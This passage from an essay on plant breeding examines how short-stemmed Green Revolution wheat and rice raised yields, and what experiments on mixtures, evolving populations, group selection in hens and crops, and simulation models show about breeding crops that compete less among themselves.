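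**Standing upright** and **more grain per unit of growth** are harder to separate. In his Nobel lecture, Borlaug said that each kilo of nitrogen had given about 10 extra kilos of grain with the old tall wheats and gave 20 to 25 with the new ones. At 50 kilos of nitrogen, about as much as C306 could use, a tall wheat would therefore give 500 extra kilos of grain and a semi-dwarf 1,000 to 1,250. At 120 kilos, the dose he recommended in India and Pakistan, the semi-dwarf would give 2,400 to 3,000. That is 1,900 to 2,500 kilos more than the tall wheat gives at 50, and the semi-dwarf would have had a little over a quarter of this advantage at the lower dose. The rest depends on the extra fertiliser, which a tall wheat could not have taken without falling over. These figures are rough, because each additional kilo of nitrogen usually adds less grain than the one before. Correcting for that would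 give the lower dose a larger share.

The advantage at 50 kilos better reflects what the plants gained by putting more of their growth into grain, although the extra shoots and flowers from Norin 10 also contributed. The advantage from the other 70 kilos comes largely from stems that stay upright. In 1968, however, Borlaug said that lodging was again holding back yields, even in wheats with two dwarfing genes, and that breeders would need a third before farmers could profitably use more fertiliser.

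Irrigation also expanded. Indian farmers sank about 70,000 private wells in the 1969–70 season, which brought 1.4 million more hectares under controlled watering. According to the World Food Prize, irrigated land in Asia doubled from 87 to 175 million hectares between 1960 and 2000, while fertiliser use rose from 2 to 70 million tonnes and grain production roughly tripled. These totals don't show how much each cause contributed, because the causes grew together and each made the others more useful. Borlaug thought improved wheats mattered little on soil that farmers had not properly fertilised, although he also reported that some Mexican varieties did very well without fertiliser.

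IR8 had another advantage that had little to do with height. Many traditional rices flower only at a certain day length, so farmers can grow them at only one time of year. IR8 flowers regardless of day length, so farmers could plant it in any season and at many latitudes. Wu and colleagues argue that this trait was as central to the new rices as the short stem, since most modern tropical-type varieties combine the two.

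**Reduced shading** between plants is the cause that matters most to the argument about competition, but it has the weakest direct evidence. Shortening every plant in a pure stand reduces shading only if the plants also have fewer or smaller leaves, or hold them more upright. Plant physiologists at Rothamsted, an English research station, reported in 1969 that short spring wheats descended from Norin 10 had much less leaf area in 1967 than two taller European varieties but yielded only slightly less grain. Each square metre of leaf seemed to produce more grain. To test whether the leaves were shading each other less, the physiologists varied the sowing rate and nitrogen so that they could compare short and tall wheats with similar leaf areas. The 1967 result is consistent with a benefit from less shading, but because the short wheats did not yield more than the tall ones, it cannot show how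 much that benefit added to the harvest.

Short stems allowed farmers to use much more fertiliser and water, which accounted for much of the doubling of wheat and rice yields. Denison instead attributes the doubling to moving resources from stems into grain, and to solving the shading problem by making all the plants short. He is right that natural selection would have rejected short plants, but the genes themselves raised yields by only 5 to 25%, and the bamboo experiment suggests that lodging was the main obstacle for rice.

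The old varieties had long stems partly because of the height race among plants. On poor soil, where the ears were light, long stems reduced the field's yield somewhat but usually stayed up. Fertiliser made the ears heavier and the stems longer, so the plants fell over more often and much more grain was lost. Breeders did remove the result of a wasteful competition, but much of the harm from it appeared only after farming had changed.

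### How far breeders meant to reduce competition

Borlaug's list of breeding goals for his Mexican programme included high yield, rust resistance, wide adaptation, good baking quality, and resistance to lodging so that farmers could fertilise heavily. It did not mention competition between plants. Vogel was also concerned with lodging. Weaker competition between wheat plants was therefore a by-product of breeding for other traits.

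The rice breeders came closer to designing a less competitive plant. IRRI's first annual report, for 1961–62, called for short, stiff stems with upright leaves of moderate size. In a 2007 interview with IRRI's magazine, Rice Today, Jennings recalled long conversations with the plant physiologist Akira Tanaka about the leaves, stems and general shape that would make rice yield more. Jennings published their conclusions in 1964, with no data, in a paper he later described as "just philosophy". Tanaka and Kawano published *Effect of mutual shading on dry-matter production in the tropical rice plant* in 1966. People at IRRI were therefore studying how rice plants shade each other while they were breeding IR8, so the reduced competition was probably not a complete accident. Still, lodging was the problem they set out to solve, and IR8 came from a cross with whatever short rice was available. Donald's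 ideotype for wheat, a model plant specified as a weak competitor, was a more deliberate attempt to limit competition.

Jennings and his colleagues selected rice plants for shortness rather than for the most grain. He recalled that the short Taiwanese rices looked terrible in the Philippines, partly because taller plants shaded them. In his second generation, the short plants grew among taller siblings that outnumbered them three to one, so a breeder who kept the plants with the most grain would probably have lost many of the short ones. The team could select for shortness directly because height was easy to see, one gene controlled most of it, and they already had good reason to believe that a field of short plants would do better.

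To shorten a crop, breeders needed both a dwarfing gene that worked and another way for farmers to control weeds, which is an unusual combination. Borlaug had known since 1948 that he wanted a shorter wheat, but for five years he had no working gene. Weed control mattered because a tall stem protects a plant against weeds as well as against its own kind. LSU AgCenter's *Evolution of rice breeding priorities based upon technology, industry needs* reports that breeders in Louisiana could not pursue short rice until a herbicide controlled the grasses that would have smothered it.

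## What happens when short and tall varieties are grown together

Short cereals grown on their own do well partly because every plant is short. To find out what happens to short plants among tall ones, researchers sow several varieties together, harvest the whole plot, and sow some of the mixed seed the next season. They don't choose which plants supply the seed, so a variety that produces little seed when grown with the others declines.

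In an experiment published in 1968, Peter Jennings, who made the cross behind IR8, and de Jesus mixed three short rices with two tall, leafy ones. One of the short rices was Taichung Native 1, a relative of IR8. Joshi, Gyawali and colleagues report in *Competition Among Wild Rice, Landrace, Improved Cultivar and F1 Hybrid Rice* (2017) that after a year of replanting, the short varieties had practically disappeared from the mixture and the tall ones supplied most of the grain. The better a variety survived in the mixture, the worse it did when grown alone.

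In an earlier trial at the same institute, described in *Studies on the competitive Ability of Rice Plant in Population*, Kawano and Tanaka (1967) planted Taichung Native 1 and Peta, the tall Indonesian parent of IR8, in separate plots and in plots where the two alternated in both directions. Some plots had no nitrogen fertiliser and others had 150 kilos per hectare.

| Nitrogen (kg per hectare) | Variety | Yield alone (tonnes per hectare) | Change in grain per plant when mixed |
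|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Peta (tall) | 4.11 | +21% |
| 0 | Taichung Native 1 (short) | 3.37 | −15% |
| 150 | Peta (tall) | 2.79 | +175% |
| 150 | Taichung Native 1 (short) | 6.06 | −46% |

With fertiliser, the short variety, Taichung Native 1, yielded more than twice as much as the tall variety, Peta, when each grew alone. In the mixture, Peta stood about 60 centimetres above Taichung Native 1. Only 43% of Taichung Native 1's grains filled, compared with 80% when it grew alone, and its harvest index dropped from 48% to 29%. Peta did far better among short neighbours than among other Peta plants.

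Kawano and Tanaka also weighed samples of a thousand grains, so one can work out how many seeds each plant set. In the fertilised mixture, a Peta plant set about 2,480 seeds and a Taichung Native 1 plant about 1,390. If a farmer sowed a random sample of that seed, the short variety would fall from half of the plants to 36%. If the ratio of seeds per plant stayed the same, its share would be about 15% after three crops and 5% after five. Without fertiliser, it would be about 18% after five. In practice the ratio would change as tall plants became more common, so these figures are only a rough guide to how fast the short variety would decline.

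Jennings and de Jesus saw an even faster decline, though they grew three crops a year. Spacing may be one reason. Kawano and Tanaka set their plants 30 centimetres apart, and they cite work by the Japanese researcher Sakai showing that competition is stronger when plants stand closer together.

The harvest gives little early warning of this change. With fertiliser, the half-and-half plots yielded 5.49 tonnes per hectare, only 9% less than the short variety alone, because Peta's gain made up for most of the short plants' loss. As Peta took over, the yield would fall towards the 2.79 tonnes that Peta gave alone. If a farmer replanted the mixture, most of the drop in yield would therefore come after the short plants had become a minority.

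In trials over two years, three Indian spring wheats also ranked in opposite orders when grown alone and when grown together. In pure stands, the dwarf HD 2160 yielded the most, followed by the semi-dwarf Kalyansona and then the tall C306. In mixtures, C306 was the strongest competitor and HD 2160 the weakest. Kalyansona yielded more when grown with HD 2160 and less when grown with C306.

Traits other than height can also help a variety take over a mixture. Joshi and colleagues describe a 1950s experiment with three soybean varieties. Within five years, a heavily branching variety that was poorly adapted to the area made up 70% of the plants, and a well-adapted one had disappeared.

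### Wheat left to evolve

A mixture of finished varieties can change only in the proportion of each variety. Crossing the varieties first recombines their genes, so researchers can follow a dwarfing gene through thousands of different plants. *Natural Selection Towards Wild-Type in Composite Cross Populations of Winter Wheat* reports such an experiment. The team intercrossed twenty varieties, pooled the seed of 93 successful crosses, and sowed it in October 2003 at four sites in southern England, two organic and two conventionally farmed with fertiliser and pesticides. Every year the team pooled the harvest from each site and resowed a sample of it, about 32,000 plants per site, without selecting any of them.

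By the tenth generation, the tall versions of both wheat dwarfing genes, Rht-B1 and Rht-D1, had become more common at all four sites. The change was larger than chance would produce in populations of that size, and larger than the change at any other gene the team tested. By the third year, the populations were already almost 10 centimetres taller than the average of their parents.

The team also estimated how each gene affected seven traits in single plants, including height, number of shoots, grain weight and flowering date. Averaged over the four sites, only the effect on height predicted which versions of the genes spread. In trials of the parent varieties in pure stands, genes that increased height tended to reduce yield, with a correlation of −0.70. They were also associated with less grain on each stem, but this relationship disappeared when the team measured single plants in the mixed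 populations.

However, every version of every gene present at the start, including the dwarfing versions, was still there after ten generations. The same paper notes that selection went further in an experimental French population, where the tall version of Rht-B1 rose from 66% to nearly 100% in 17 generations. If about 1% of the dwarfing version was left by then, plants that carried it had set roughly a fifth fewer seeds per generation than plants without it. Taichung Native 1 set 26% fewer seeds than Peta without fertiliser and 44% fewer with it. Goldringer, Enjalbert and colleagues (2001), in *Strong selection in wheat populations during ten generations of dynamic management*, also found that taller plants set more grain in evolving French populations, which they attribute to competition between different genotypes.

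Shading may not explain all of the decline. Dwarf wheats also have shorter coleoptiles and less vigorous seedlings, which could put them at a disadvantage before any neighbour shades them. The English experiment cannot separate these effects, because the same genes cause both the short height and the weaker seedlings.

The English team considered whether breeders could prevent the reversal by starting with a population in which every plant carries the dwarfing versions, leaving no tall versions for selection to bring back. But the team doubts this would be enough, because many other genes affect height. Some of these were already changing in the team's populations, including genes that control flowering time and also make the plants taller. Fixing all of them would remove much of the diversity that such a population is meant to have.

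Barley breeders had similar doubts in the 1940s. Kawano and Tanaka quote C. A. Suneson, who studied a mixture of four barleys and warned that resowing a mixed population in bulk would not necessarily keep the plants with the highest yield or the best disease resistance.

### Thirty-five wheats in China

Weiner and his colleagues used a larger set of varieties to test whether the weakest competitor always produces the highest-yielding field, as these experiments might suggest. ScienceNordic's *We have bred "selfish" plants for thousands of years* reports that they sowed 35 wheats in China, some old and some modern, both in plots of a single variety and in plots where all 35 grew together. They compared how well individual plants of each variety did in the mixture with how much that variety yielded alone.

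The relationship between a variety's success in the mixture and its yield when grown alone was hump-shaped. Varieties that did badly in the mixture also yielded little alone. Varieties of middling success yielded the most alone, 35% more than the most successful ones, whose yields were mediocre. Up to a point, then, a plant that does better among its neighbours also tends to make a better field, but beyond that its extra success comes at the expense of the field's yield.

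The left side of the hump exists because a variety that suffers from disease or does not suit the local climate grows poorly whatever stands beside it. Among healthier varieties, the best competitors are more likely to owe their advantage to traits that harm their neighbours, such as extra height or leaf.

The 35% yield gain in the trial comes from comparing middling competitors with the strongest ones. Few farmers today grow the strongest ones, since modern wheats already compete less than old ones, so the trial doesn't support ScienceNordic's claim that farmers could raise yields by as much as 35%. Any further gain depends on where current varieties fall on the hump-shaped curve of yield against competitiveness. If they are already near the top, making them even less competitive would lower yields.

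The hump also helps explain why smaller studies disagree. In a trial with a few varieties from its right-hand side, yield will fall steadily as competitive ability rises, as it did for the five rices and the three Indian wheats. A trial that includes some unhealthy or badly adapted varieties may show the reverse.

### Strong competitors that also yield well

Joshi and colleagues cite three papers, on barley and soybean, which found that stronger competitors tended to yield less in pure stands. But they also cite the geneticist R. W. Allard, who held that well-adapted varieties compete strongly against poorly adapted ones, and a 1938 barley study by Harlan and Martini, who thought that agronomically poor types were also poor competitors. According to Kawano and Tanaka, Sakai treated competitive ability as an inherited trait independent of yield.

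Kawano and Tanaka found a clear counterexample in their second experiment. They compared Taichung Native 1 with two other rices that matured at about the same time, B 5580 and Tainan-3, at two spacings and two nitrogen levels. Taichung Native 1 had the highest yield when grown alone in all four conditions, and it was also the strongest competitor overall. At the closer spacing with fertiliser, its plants produced 44% more grain beside B 5580 than among plants of their own variety, while B 5580's yield fell by 57%.

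Taichung Native 1 gained 26% beside Tainan-3 even though Tainan-3's stems were 28 centimetres longer in the same plots, so height does not explain the gain. The short variety had more ears per plant than either rival, and about twice as many at the wide spacing, so it may have competed by filling the space around it with shoots. Taichung Native 1 did badly against Peta, which was much taller and had more leaf. How well a variety competes therefore depends on its neighbours.

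Height also mattered little in an experiment with plants of similar size. Golan, Abbai and Schnurbusch (2022), in *Exploring the trade-off between individual fitness and community performance of wheat crops*, grew 47 lines of a modern durum wheat that carried pieces of wild wheat's chromosomes. Most were between 70 and 85 centimetres tall. In a mixed stand in a glasshouse, the weight of the main stem's ear explained 43% of the differences in individual success, and the number of side shoots another 26%. In pure field plots, the number of grains per ear was the best predictor of yield. These traits differ but do not conflict, and a plant could combine them.

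Leaf length came closer to a real conflict between individual success and crop yield. In the glasshouse, the team used a green filter to imitate the shade of a crop, and plants that responded by lengthening their second leaf did better as individuals. In the field, lines with longer second leaves produced slightly less ear weight per square metre. That effect was weak, and a result like it would turn up by chance about one time in twelve.

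Joshi and colleagues' own trial shows that a tall plant can harm its neighbours without gaining anything. They planted wild rice in alternate rows with an improved variety, Chaite-6, which produced 58% less grain in the mixture than it did alone. The wild rice was about twice as tall, but it fell over and produced no more grain in the mixture than in its own plots. The trial was small, with only two plots of each kind, and yields varied a great deal.

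Evolving populations do not always yield badly. Weedon and Finckh (2021), in *Response of Wheat Composite Cross Populations to Disease and Climate Variation*, followed three wheat populations over 13 generations of natural selection. Under organic farming, the populations performed about as well as more recent varieties, even though their parents were older. They came from wheats that suited low-input farming, so they probably had less restraint to lose. They also did relatively well under some environmental stresses, where a mixture of plants can be an advantage.

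Mixtures of ordinary varieties can even yield more than pure stands. *Shift in beneficial interactions during crop evolution* (Fréville, Montazeaud and colleagues, 2022) puts the average advantage at 2 to 5%. In barley and rice, for example, sturdier plants can hold up weaker ones that would otherwise fall over. But *Intervarietal Mixtures of Rice and Incidence of Brown-spot Disease* (Grümmer and Roy, 1966) reported that one rice variety's effect on another was helpful nearly as often as harmful.

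These gains do not contradict the experiments with replanted seed. A mixture can yield well this year even if one of its varieties sets much less seed than the others. If the farmer resows the harvest, that variety will make up a smaller share of next year's mixture. A farmer who mixes fresh seed each year avoids this.

### When to expect the trade-off

The best evidence on this point comes from Kawano and Tanaka, who grew the same two rice varieties, the tall Peta and the short Taichung Native 1, with and without nitrogen. Without nitrogen, Peta was the stronger competitor and also yielded 0.74 tonnes per hectare more when grown alone. The stronger competitor yielded less when grown alone only in the fertilised plots. On poor soil, plants stay small and shade each other less, and tall rice is less likely to fall over. Breeders of crops for poor soils might therefore have little reason to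 want a weak competitor.

Selection for height can still occur on less productive land. In the English experiment, the tall versions of the dwarfing genes spread at both the organic sites, which yielded about 5.3 tonnes per hectare, and the conventional ones, which yielded about 9.5. Less intensive farming may reduce the harm from competition, but it did not prevent the competition there.

The trade-off should also be clearest among healthy, locally suited varieties that differ mainly in height or leaf area. Where varieties differ in disease resistance or general vigour, the better one is likely to yield more both in a mixture and when grown separately. Plant density matters too, because widely spaced plants can take few resources from one another.

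How fast restraint disappears depends on how much seed a restrained plant sets next to a competitive one, not on how much restraint adds to yield. A restrained variety with a large enough advantage in other ways can hold its share for a while. In Cossani and Sadras's shared plots, for example, the modern Scepter yielded about as much as the old, tall Halberd. If their grains were of similar size, Scepter would keep about half of the next crop. But those plots alternated the two wheats by row, so each plant's nearest neighbours were of its own variety. In a field sown from blended seed, a Scepter plant could have Halberds on every side, and Scepter's share would probably fall faster.

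## Two ways to breed a less competitive crop

Less competitive plants tend to do badly when grown among more competitive ones, as the short rices did among tall ones, so a breeder who keeps the plants with the most grain will throw many of them away. To avoid this, the breeder can decide in advance what a less competitive plant looks like and keep the plants that fit the description, or grow the candidates in groups and keep the group with the biggest harvest, whatever its plants look like.

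### Donald's ideal wheat

C. M. Donald set out the first approach in 1968. Breeders at the time mostly removed defects, such as susceptibility to a disease, or selected for yield without asking which features produced it. Donald wanted them to also design an ideotype, a model plant with features they had reason to think would raise the yield of a whole crop, and then breed towards it. His wheat ideotype had six main features.

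| Feature | What it should do in a crowded field |
|---|---|
| Short, strong stem | Uses less material on straw and stays up under a heavy ear |
| Few, small, upright leaves | Lets light through to lower leaves and to neighbours |
| Large ear, with many flowers for the plant's weight | Gives the plant's sugars somewhere to go |
| Upright ear | Shades the leaves below it less |
| Awns, the bristles on the ear | Add green surface close to the grain |
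| A single stem, with no side shoots | Saves growth that would crowd the neighbours |

A plant like this needs little light and soil for each gram it grows. Donald meant it for fertile soil and dense sowing, where plants crowd each other most, and he expected farmers to change how they sowed, fertilised and weeded to suit it. For example, the plant has a single stem, so it can't fill gaps with side shoots as ordinary wheat does, and the farmer has to sow enough seed to fill the field.

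Donald made two predictions from the idea that a good crop plant is a weak competitor for its size. Varieties that do best when widely spaced should not be the ones that do best when crowded, and varieties that beat others in a mixture should yield less in a pure stand. The first prediction matters because breeders often make their first choices among widely spaced plants. The second held only partly in the trials of rice mixtures and of Weiner's 35 wheats.

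### Looking for what natural selection rejected

Denison gave a more general reason to look for plants of this kind. If wild plants lack some simple genetic change, it probably put the plants that carried it at a disadvantage, or it would have spread long ago. That disadvantage may not matter to farmers. The clearest example is a change that makes a plant lose to its neighbours, which does no harm in a field where all the plants are the same.

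Weiner used this argument to criticise how funders spend research money. The Gates Foundation and public agencies in the US and the EU pay for work on making photosynthesis more efficient. But natural selection has acted on the light-capturing reactions for over three billion years, and all photosynthetic organisms use the same basic ones. Many plants also lose much of the energy they capture to a side reaction called photorespiration. Some, such as maize, can avoid it. This ability evolved many separate times, but most plants still lack it, which suggests that it has drawbacks. In 2019, a team of genetic engineers built a new way of avoiding photorespiration, and one of their lines grew faster early on. Weiner complains that they never asked why no plant had evolved the same solution.

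He proposes that breeders ask whether any planned change would help a single plant in the field. Changes that would help have probably already undergone natural selection, so changes that would not are more promising.

Denison is less strict than this and thinks the recent rise in carbon dioxide may have left some room to improve photosynthesis. Weiner finds that unlikely. Carbon dioxide was much higher in the distant past, and a few places have had naturally high levels for thousands of years, but there is no evidence that photosynthetic reactions differed in those periods or places.

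Under heavy nitrogen, a stronger stem helps the individual plant as well as the field, because a plant that lodges, or falls over, loses its own grain. Breeders who relied on Weiner's question would therefore have considered resistance to lodging an unpromising goal, yet it accounts for much of what the short cereals achieved. Weiner allows an exception for major changes in the environment. He doubts that fertile fields differ enough from wild habitats to leave room for better basic processes such as photosynthesis, and he may be right. But they differed enough to make stronger stems a large advantage.

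### Why breeders were slow to take it up

Breeders had some reason to associate weak competitors with weak plants, since many plants that do badly among their neighbours are sick or badly adapted. The few that do badly because they compete less look much the same in a crowded row.

The success of short wheat and rice did little to change this, because breeders credited it to better individual plants rather than to reduced competition. The short plants put more of their growth into grain and stayed upright. Weiner complains that breeders took only height from Donald's design. Height was also the easiest feature to use, since a breeder can remove the tall plants in the first rounds of selection.

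The rest of the design was harder to achieve. Biernaskie notes that breeders have struggled to get the desired traits into one plant. There may also be useful traits that nobody has thought of. In *Increasing plant group productivity through latent genetic variation for cooperation*, the plant geneticist Samuel Wuest and his colleagues point out that people often can't see which traits matter in a dense stand, especially below ground. Breeders don't need to know which traits matter if they compare the harvests of whole groups instead.

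### Griffing's theory of group selection

The geneticist B. Griffing worked out a theory for this in the 1960s. Montazeaud, Rousset and colleagues (2020), in *Farming plant cooperation in crops*, credit his early work as the basis for later models that separate the direct effect of an individual's genes on its own yield from their indirect effect on its neighbors' yield.

Suppose ten plants share a plot, and a short plant among short neighbours sets 100 seeds. A tall plant sets 9 more seeds but reduces each of its nine neighbours' output by 2 seeds. Its direct effect is +9 and its indirect effects add up to −18, so each tall plant lowers the plot's total by 9 seeds.

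| Plot of ten | Seeds per tall plant | Seeds per short plant | Seeds in the plot |
|---|---|---|---|
| All short | – | 100 | 1,000 |
| Five tall, five short | 101 | 90 | 955 |
| All tall | 91 | – | 910 |

A breeder who picks the highest-yielding single plants from the mixed plot will keep the tall ones, and the next plots will yield less. Comparing the yields of whole plots instead would lead the breeder to keep the plot with the fewest tall plants. If better competitors always harmed their neighbours this much, selecting individual plants for yield would lower the yield of the whole crop.

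The example also shows why it helps to fill each plot with a single type. If breeders fill plots at random from a mixed population, one plot might have four tall plants and another six. Their totals are 964 and 946, a 2% difference that slightly better soil could easily hide. If every plot contains a single type, the totals are 1,000 for short plants and 910 for tall ones. That 9% difference is much easier to see, and no short plant loses seed to a tall neighbour.

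Biernaskie suggests that a similar calculation could add traits to Donald's list. A researcher would measure a trait in many plants and their neighbours, then estimate how each plant's yield depends on its own trait and on its neighbours'. A good candidate would raise the neighbours' yield a lot and lower the plant's own yield little or not at all.

Animal breeders have used these methods far more than crop breeders. Tree breeders have also used them, though less than animal breeders. Montazeaud and colleagues report that indirect effects account for a significant part of the inherited differences in pigs' growth rate and laying hens' survival.

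### Hens selected by the cage

The best-known experiment on group selection in farming used hens. Laying hens that share a crowded cage can injure and kill one another, so a breeder who picks the best layer in a cage may be picking an aggressive hen.

*Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (Muir, 1996) describes an experiment that began in 1982 with a line of White Leghorns, a common laying breed. Muir housed each cock's daughters together in a cage and kept or rejected each family as a group. A bullying hen could still win more feed, but if her sisters died, the whole family was less likely to supply the next generation. Muir also kept an unselected line with about as many breeding birds and housed those hens one to a cage.

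The share of selected hens in shared cages that died within the year fell from 68% in the second generation to 8.8% in the sixth. Egg production also rose, according to Montazeaud and colleagues, and part of the increase must have come from better survival. Vain and colleagues add that the hens became less aggressive, although Muir had selected for egg production in the group.

The unselected hens lived alone, so we don't know how many would have died in shared cages during the same years. Craig and Muir (1996), a companion paper on behaviour, made a fairer comparison by keeping hens from the selected line, the unselected line and a commercial strain both in single cages and in cages of twelve. Still, mortality fell from 68% to 8.8% in four generations, a drop so large that better housing or luck is unlikely to explain all of it.

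The hens were easier to improve than a crop because many of them were dying, so there was a lot of harm to remove, whereas breeders of modern wheat and barley start from varieties that already compete less than their ancestors did. Each cage also held half-sisters or closer relatives, which made the families differ from one another.

### A search for restraint in thale cress

Wuest and his colleagues developed a way to find genes for restraint without growing large plots. They tested it on thale cress (*Arabidopsis thaliana*), a small weed that plant geneticists often use. They grew 98 natural types of the plant, with two plants to a pot. In one trial, they paired each type with another plant of the same type. In the other, they paired it with each of ten tester types. They used 2,134 pots in total and weighed the growth above ground.

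The types that grew well beside the testers mostly grew well beside their own kind too, because they were vigorous. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship and measured how far each type lay from it. A type got a high score for cooperation if it did better beside its own kind than the curve predicted from its growth beside the testers. This separates restraint from general vigor, which breeders have found hard to do by eye.

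They then compared the scores with the plants' DNA at about 214,000 positions. One region on the third chromosome explained roughly a quarter of the differences in score. The rarer version, which 18% of the natural types carried, was associated with more cooperation. The region did not show up when the researchers analyzed the two kinds of weight separately, so a breeder who looked only at yield would have missed it.

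To check the result, they took six types with the cooperative version and seven of similar size without it, and sowed each as a pure stand at three densities. At the highest density, 25 plants in a pot eight centimetres across, the cooperative types grew 15% more than the others. In the earlier mixed pots, they had grown about 4% less. The advantage in pure stands increased with density, as Donald would have expected.

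The researchers were surprised to find the cooperative version of the gene so widespread in the wild, because a version that makes plants lose to their neighbours should be rare. They think disease resistance explains why it is common. The cooperative version was associated with resistance to one strain of downy mildew. When a root parasite accidentally got into one of their experiments, plants with the cooperative version also had healthier roots, and where the disease was severe they beat their competitive neighbours.

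This fits Denison's argument if we add that natural selection may, for reasons unrelated to cooperation, keep some of the traits that breeders want. Breeders could find more of these traits by searching wild plants and old varieties. But the researchers grew thale cress in small pots and weighed its leaves and stems, not its seed. The dwarfing genes show that single genes can have large effects of this kind in crops too, and Wuest and his colleagues think a wider search with their method may find others.

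### Three ways to choose the seed

Montazeaud and colleagues used a computer model to compare ways of selecting for restraint. In the model, a plant growing alone sets the most seed at a height of 100 centimetres. Each plant casts a triangle of shade that widens towards the ground. A plant loses seed in proportion to how much its neighbours' triangles overlap its own, so it loses more seed when its neighbours are taller or closer.

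The model farm has several fields, and the three schemes differ only in where next year's seed comes from. In the first, each field supplies its own. In the second, the farmer pools the harvest of all the fields and sows every field from the pool, so a productive field contributes more seed. In the third, the farmer sows every field with seed from the best one.

In the short-term test, the farm had five fields of 200 plants, spaced five centimetres apart. Starting heights averaged 100 centimetres but varied widely. Each field began every generation from only two seeds, which the farmer multiplied in equal numbers. The yields are averages over 20 runs. The last column of the table comes from much longer runs with 20 fields, in which the researchers also varied the number of founding seeds.

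| Where next year's seed comes from | Yield after 20 generations | Height of close-set plants after 5,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| Each field's own harvest | −5% | Well above 100 cm, however few seeds found each field |
| The pooled harvest of all fields | +15% | Short when a single seed founds each field, taller with more |
| The best field only | +110% | Short when one or two seeds found each field, taller with 100 |

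The first scheme fails even when each field starts from a single seed and its plants are almost identical. A field of short plants produces more seed than its neighbour, but the extra seed never leaves the field, so the higher yield doesn't increase the field's share of the next generation. Any taller mutant that appears in the field takes light from the others and leaves more offspring. Pooling the harvests gives productive fields a larger share of the next generation, and sowing only from the best field means the whole next generation descends from it.

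But a comparison between fields works only if the fields differ. When each field starts from a hundred seeds, every field holds a similar mixture of tall and short plants, so the best field is hardly better than the rest, for the reason Griffing's arithmetic shows. Within each field, the tall plants still shade the short ones. The researchers found that choosing the best field then no longer produces short plants. They argue that writers on group selection in crops had missed this because they called for selection among groups without considering how alike the plants in each group were.

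In the model, the population could also settle at either of two heights, depending on its starting height. This happened at some close spacings when the seed came from the pooled harvest or the best field. A population that started short ended up short and productive, while one that started tall stayed tall. This is probably because very tall, close plants already shade each other almost completely, so a field that is a few centimetres shorter gets hardly any more light. Small reductions in height then bring no benefit, even though a large one would.

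Real crops may have been caught in this trap. Early farmers seem to have chosen fairly tall wild plants, and most wheats in Europe and the United States were still very tall in the mid-twentieth century. Montazeaud and colleagues wonder whether breeders could have shortened them by selecting among local varieties alone. If not, a breeder might first need a gene with a large effect, perhaps from an old variety or a wild relative, before comparing groups can do much. The dwarfing genes from East Asia had such an effect, cutting the plants' height in one step.

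The 110% gain is not a forecast for wheat, because in the model only height matters and the plants start at a height that suits a plant growing alone. Breeders have already made much of that gain in real cereals. The model also leaves out weather and uneven soil, which make the best plot hard to identify, so the researchers suggest replicating the plots or taking seed from several of the best. They think a programme could start with as few as five plots of 200 to 300 plants. They also suggest breeders could one day mix varieties that share the genes for competition but differ in other ways, such as disease resistance.

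### Eight generations of oats and barley

Vain and colleagues tried the best-field scheme with real cereals. They chose the oat cross and the barley cross that gave the most protein per hectare among their 38 crosses between modern varieties. From January 2018, they sowed ten plots of each cross per generation, and later eight. They used 700 seeds per square metre, well above the recommended density, to make the plants crowd each other. They harvested every plot and sowed each cross's next generation entirely from its plot with the most protein. They grew one generation in a greenhouse each winter and one in the field each summer, which made eight generations in four years.

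Both crops yielded more grain and protein by the end than in their first summer in the field, although the rise slowed and may have stopped. Three registered varieties of each crop grew nearby in the same years for comparison. The barley improved relative to these varieties, but the oats showed no clear trend.

The plants changed in ways that nobody had directly selected for. They grew less root, as expected if competition below ground had been wasteful. But they also produced more straw, had thicker growth for their height, and grew taller, whereas Donald's design calls for a short plant. The researchers suspect that breeders since the Green Revolution may have made some cereals shorter than is best for catching light. If so, comparing groups has the advantage that it can correct a mistake in the specified design.

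The evidence that group selection caused the gains is weak, as Vain and colleagues acknowledge. They had no unselected line from the same crosses, grown over the same generations, for comparison. Plants from a cross keep changing for several generations as their genes settle, and natural selection within the plots could have removed poor plants. The researchers also list hybrid vigour, the extra growth of plants with mixed gene pairs, but it seems less likely to explain a rise because it fades as the plants fertilise themselves.

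The statistics can't make up for the missing line. The researchers fitted a curve for the trend and a term for rainfall. Together these have four adjustable numbers, and only four of the generations grew in the field, so the formula can match the four yearly averages exactly, whatever caused them. The comparison with registered varieties is better because they shared the weather, but the breeders sowed the registered varieties less densely, and a gain in grain like the barley's would turn up by chance about one time in 24. In the greenhouse, yields fell over the same period. Half of the rounds of selection took place there and favored plants that did well in conditions no farmer uses.

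Another weakness of the design was low relatedness within plots. Every plot of a cross started with much the same mixture of plants, so the plots differed little at first. Vain and colleagues recommend that future experiments start each plot with seeds from a single mother plant. They also recommend comparison lines bred from a randomly chosen plot or from the best individual plants.

Biernaskie would go further and make the lines uniform before comparing any groups. One method, single-seed descent, takes one seed from each plant in every generation, without choosing among the plants, until each family is nearly uniform. Another, the doubled haploid, starts from a cell with a single set of chromosomes and doubles that set, which gives a uniform line in one step. The breeder can then use each plot to evaluate one type of plant.

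Breeders need many plots to select groups, and one of the open questions Weiner lists is how to do it without planting thousands of them. Genetic markers like the one in thale cress might reduce the number of plots, if breeders can find such markers in crops.

### Working with natural selection

Biernaskie objects to describing breeding for restraint as a fight against natural selection, because in his model competitiveness settles at 1 − R, where R is the relatedness within a group, so it is low among close relatives. A breeder who sows uniform plots and keeps the best ones imitates what natural selection would do if wheat lived in uniform groups. On this view, the breeder must get the relatedness within each group right, as the simulations also suggest.

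The disagreement matters in practice because breeders could also use cooperation that natural selection has already produced. Biernaskie finds such cooperation within a single plant. A wheat plant can grow many genetically identical stems, each with its own ear, and natural selection has had millions of years to make them work together. There is evidence that the parts of a plant share resources, divide the work of gathering them and avoid competing with each other.

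Biernaskie therefore proposes a "colonial" ideotype that is nearly the opposite of Donald's. Farmers would sow few plants per square metre, and each would spread into a large clump with many stems. Most of a stem's neighbours would then belong to the same plant, whereas Donald's crop consists of many small plants that have to hold back from one another.

The evidence so far is mixed. In soybeans, an unbranched type sown densely can yield more than a branching type sown sparsely. In some newer wheat trials, extremely sparse sowing yielded more than the usual density. Sparse crops might also make it easier to grow different varieties or species together, since the plants would interact less. Biernaskie considers this important because uniform crops suffer more from pests, disease and weeds.

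The difficulty is the spacing. Weiner notes that plants produce as much growth as the site allows only if they are dense enough, so sparse plants have to spread quickly or they waste light and soil. But a plant that spreads quickly is also a strong competitor wherever it meets another. In a field of one variety, the clumps would still gain from holding back at their edges, though natural selection has not particularly favored this. Biernaskie says the idea needs more research before anyone can tell whether such a crop could outyield a dense one.

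## Roots, leaves and tassels

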